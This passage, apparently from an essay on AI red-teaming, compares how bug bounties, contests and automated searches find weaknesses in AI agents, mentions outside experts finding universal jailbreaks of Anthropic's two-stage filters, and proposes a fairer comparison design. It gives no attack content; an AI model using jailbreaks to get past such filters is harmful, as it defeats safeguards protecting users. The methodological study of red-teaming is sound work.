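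This is probably an underestimate, because both groups tend to find the easy weaknesses. The estimate also depends on how the company decides whether two attacks exploit the same weakness, and it leaves out anything neither group could have found, such as the deleted contracts.

### One system, two kinds of search

Two tests described earlier compared different searches of the same system. In one, experts working outside Anthropic's bounty found universal jailbreaks of its two-stage filters that bounty participants had missed. In the other, by Nasr and colleagues, the automated search found no vulnerable scenarios that the contest had missed among those both attempted, though it might have found different attacks.

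Neither test isolates the effect of the arrangement, because the groups also differed in their tools, effort or goals. A fairer test would give bounty hunters, contest participants and a red team the same version of an agent, equal budgets and the same definition of harm, and count the distinct weaknesses each group found. The company would also have to update the agent partway through, or the test would leave out the faulty update, the weakness that continuous red-teaming is best placed to catch.
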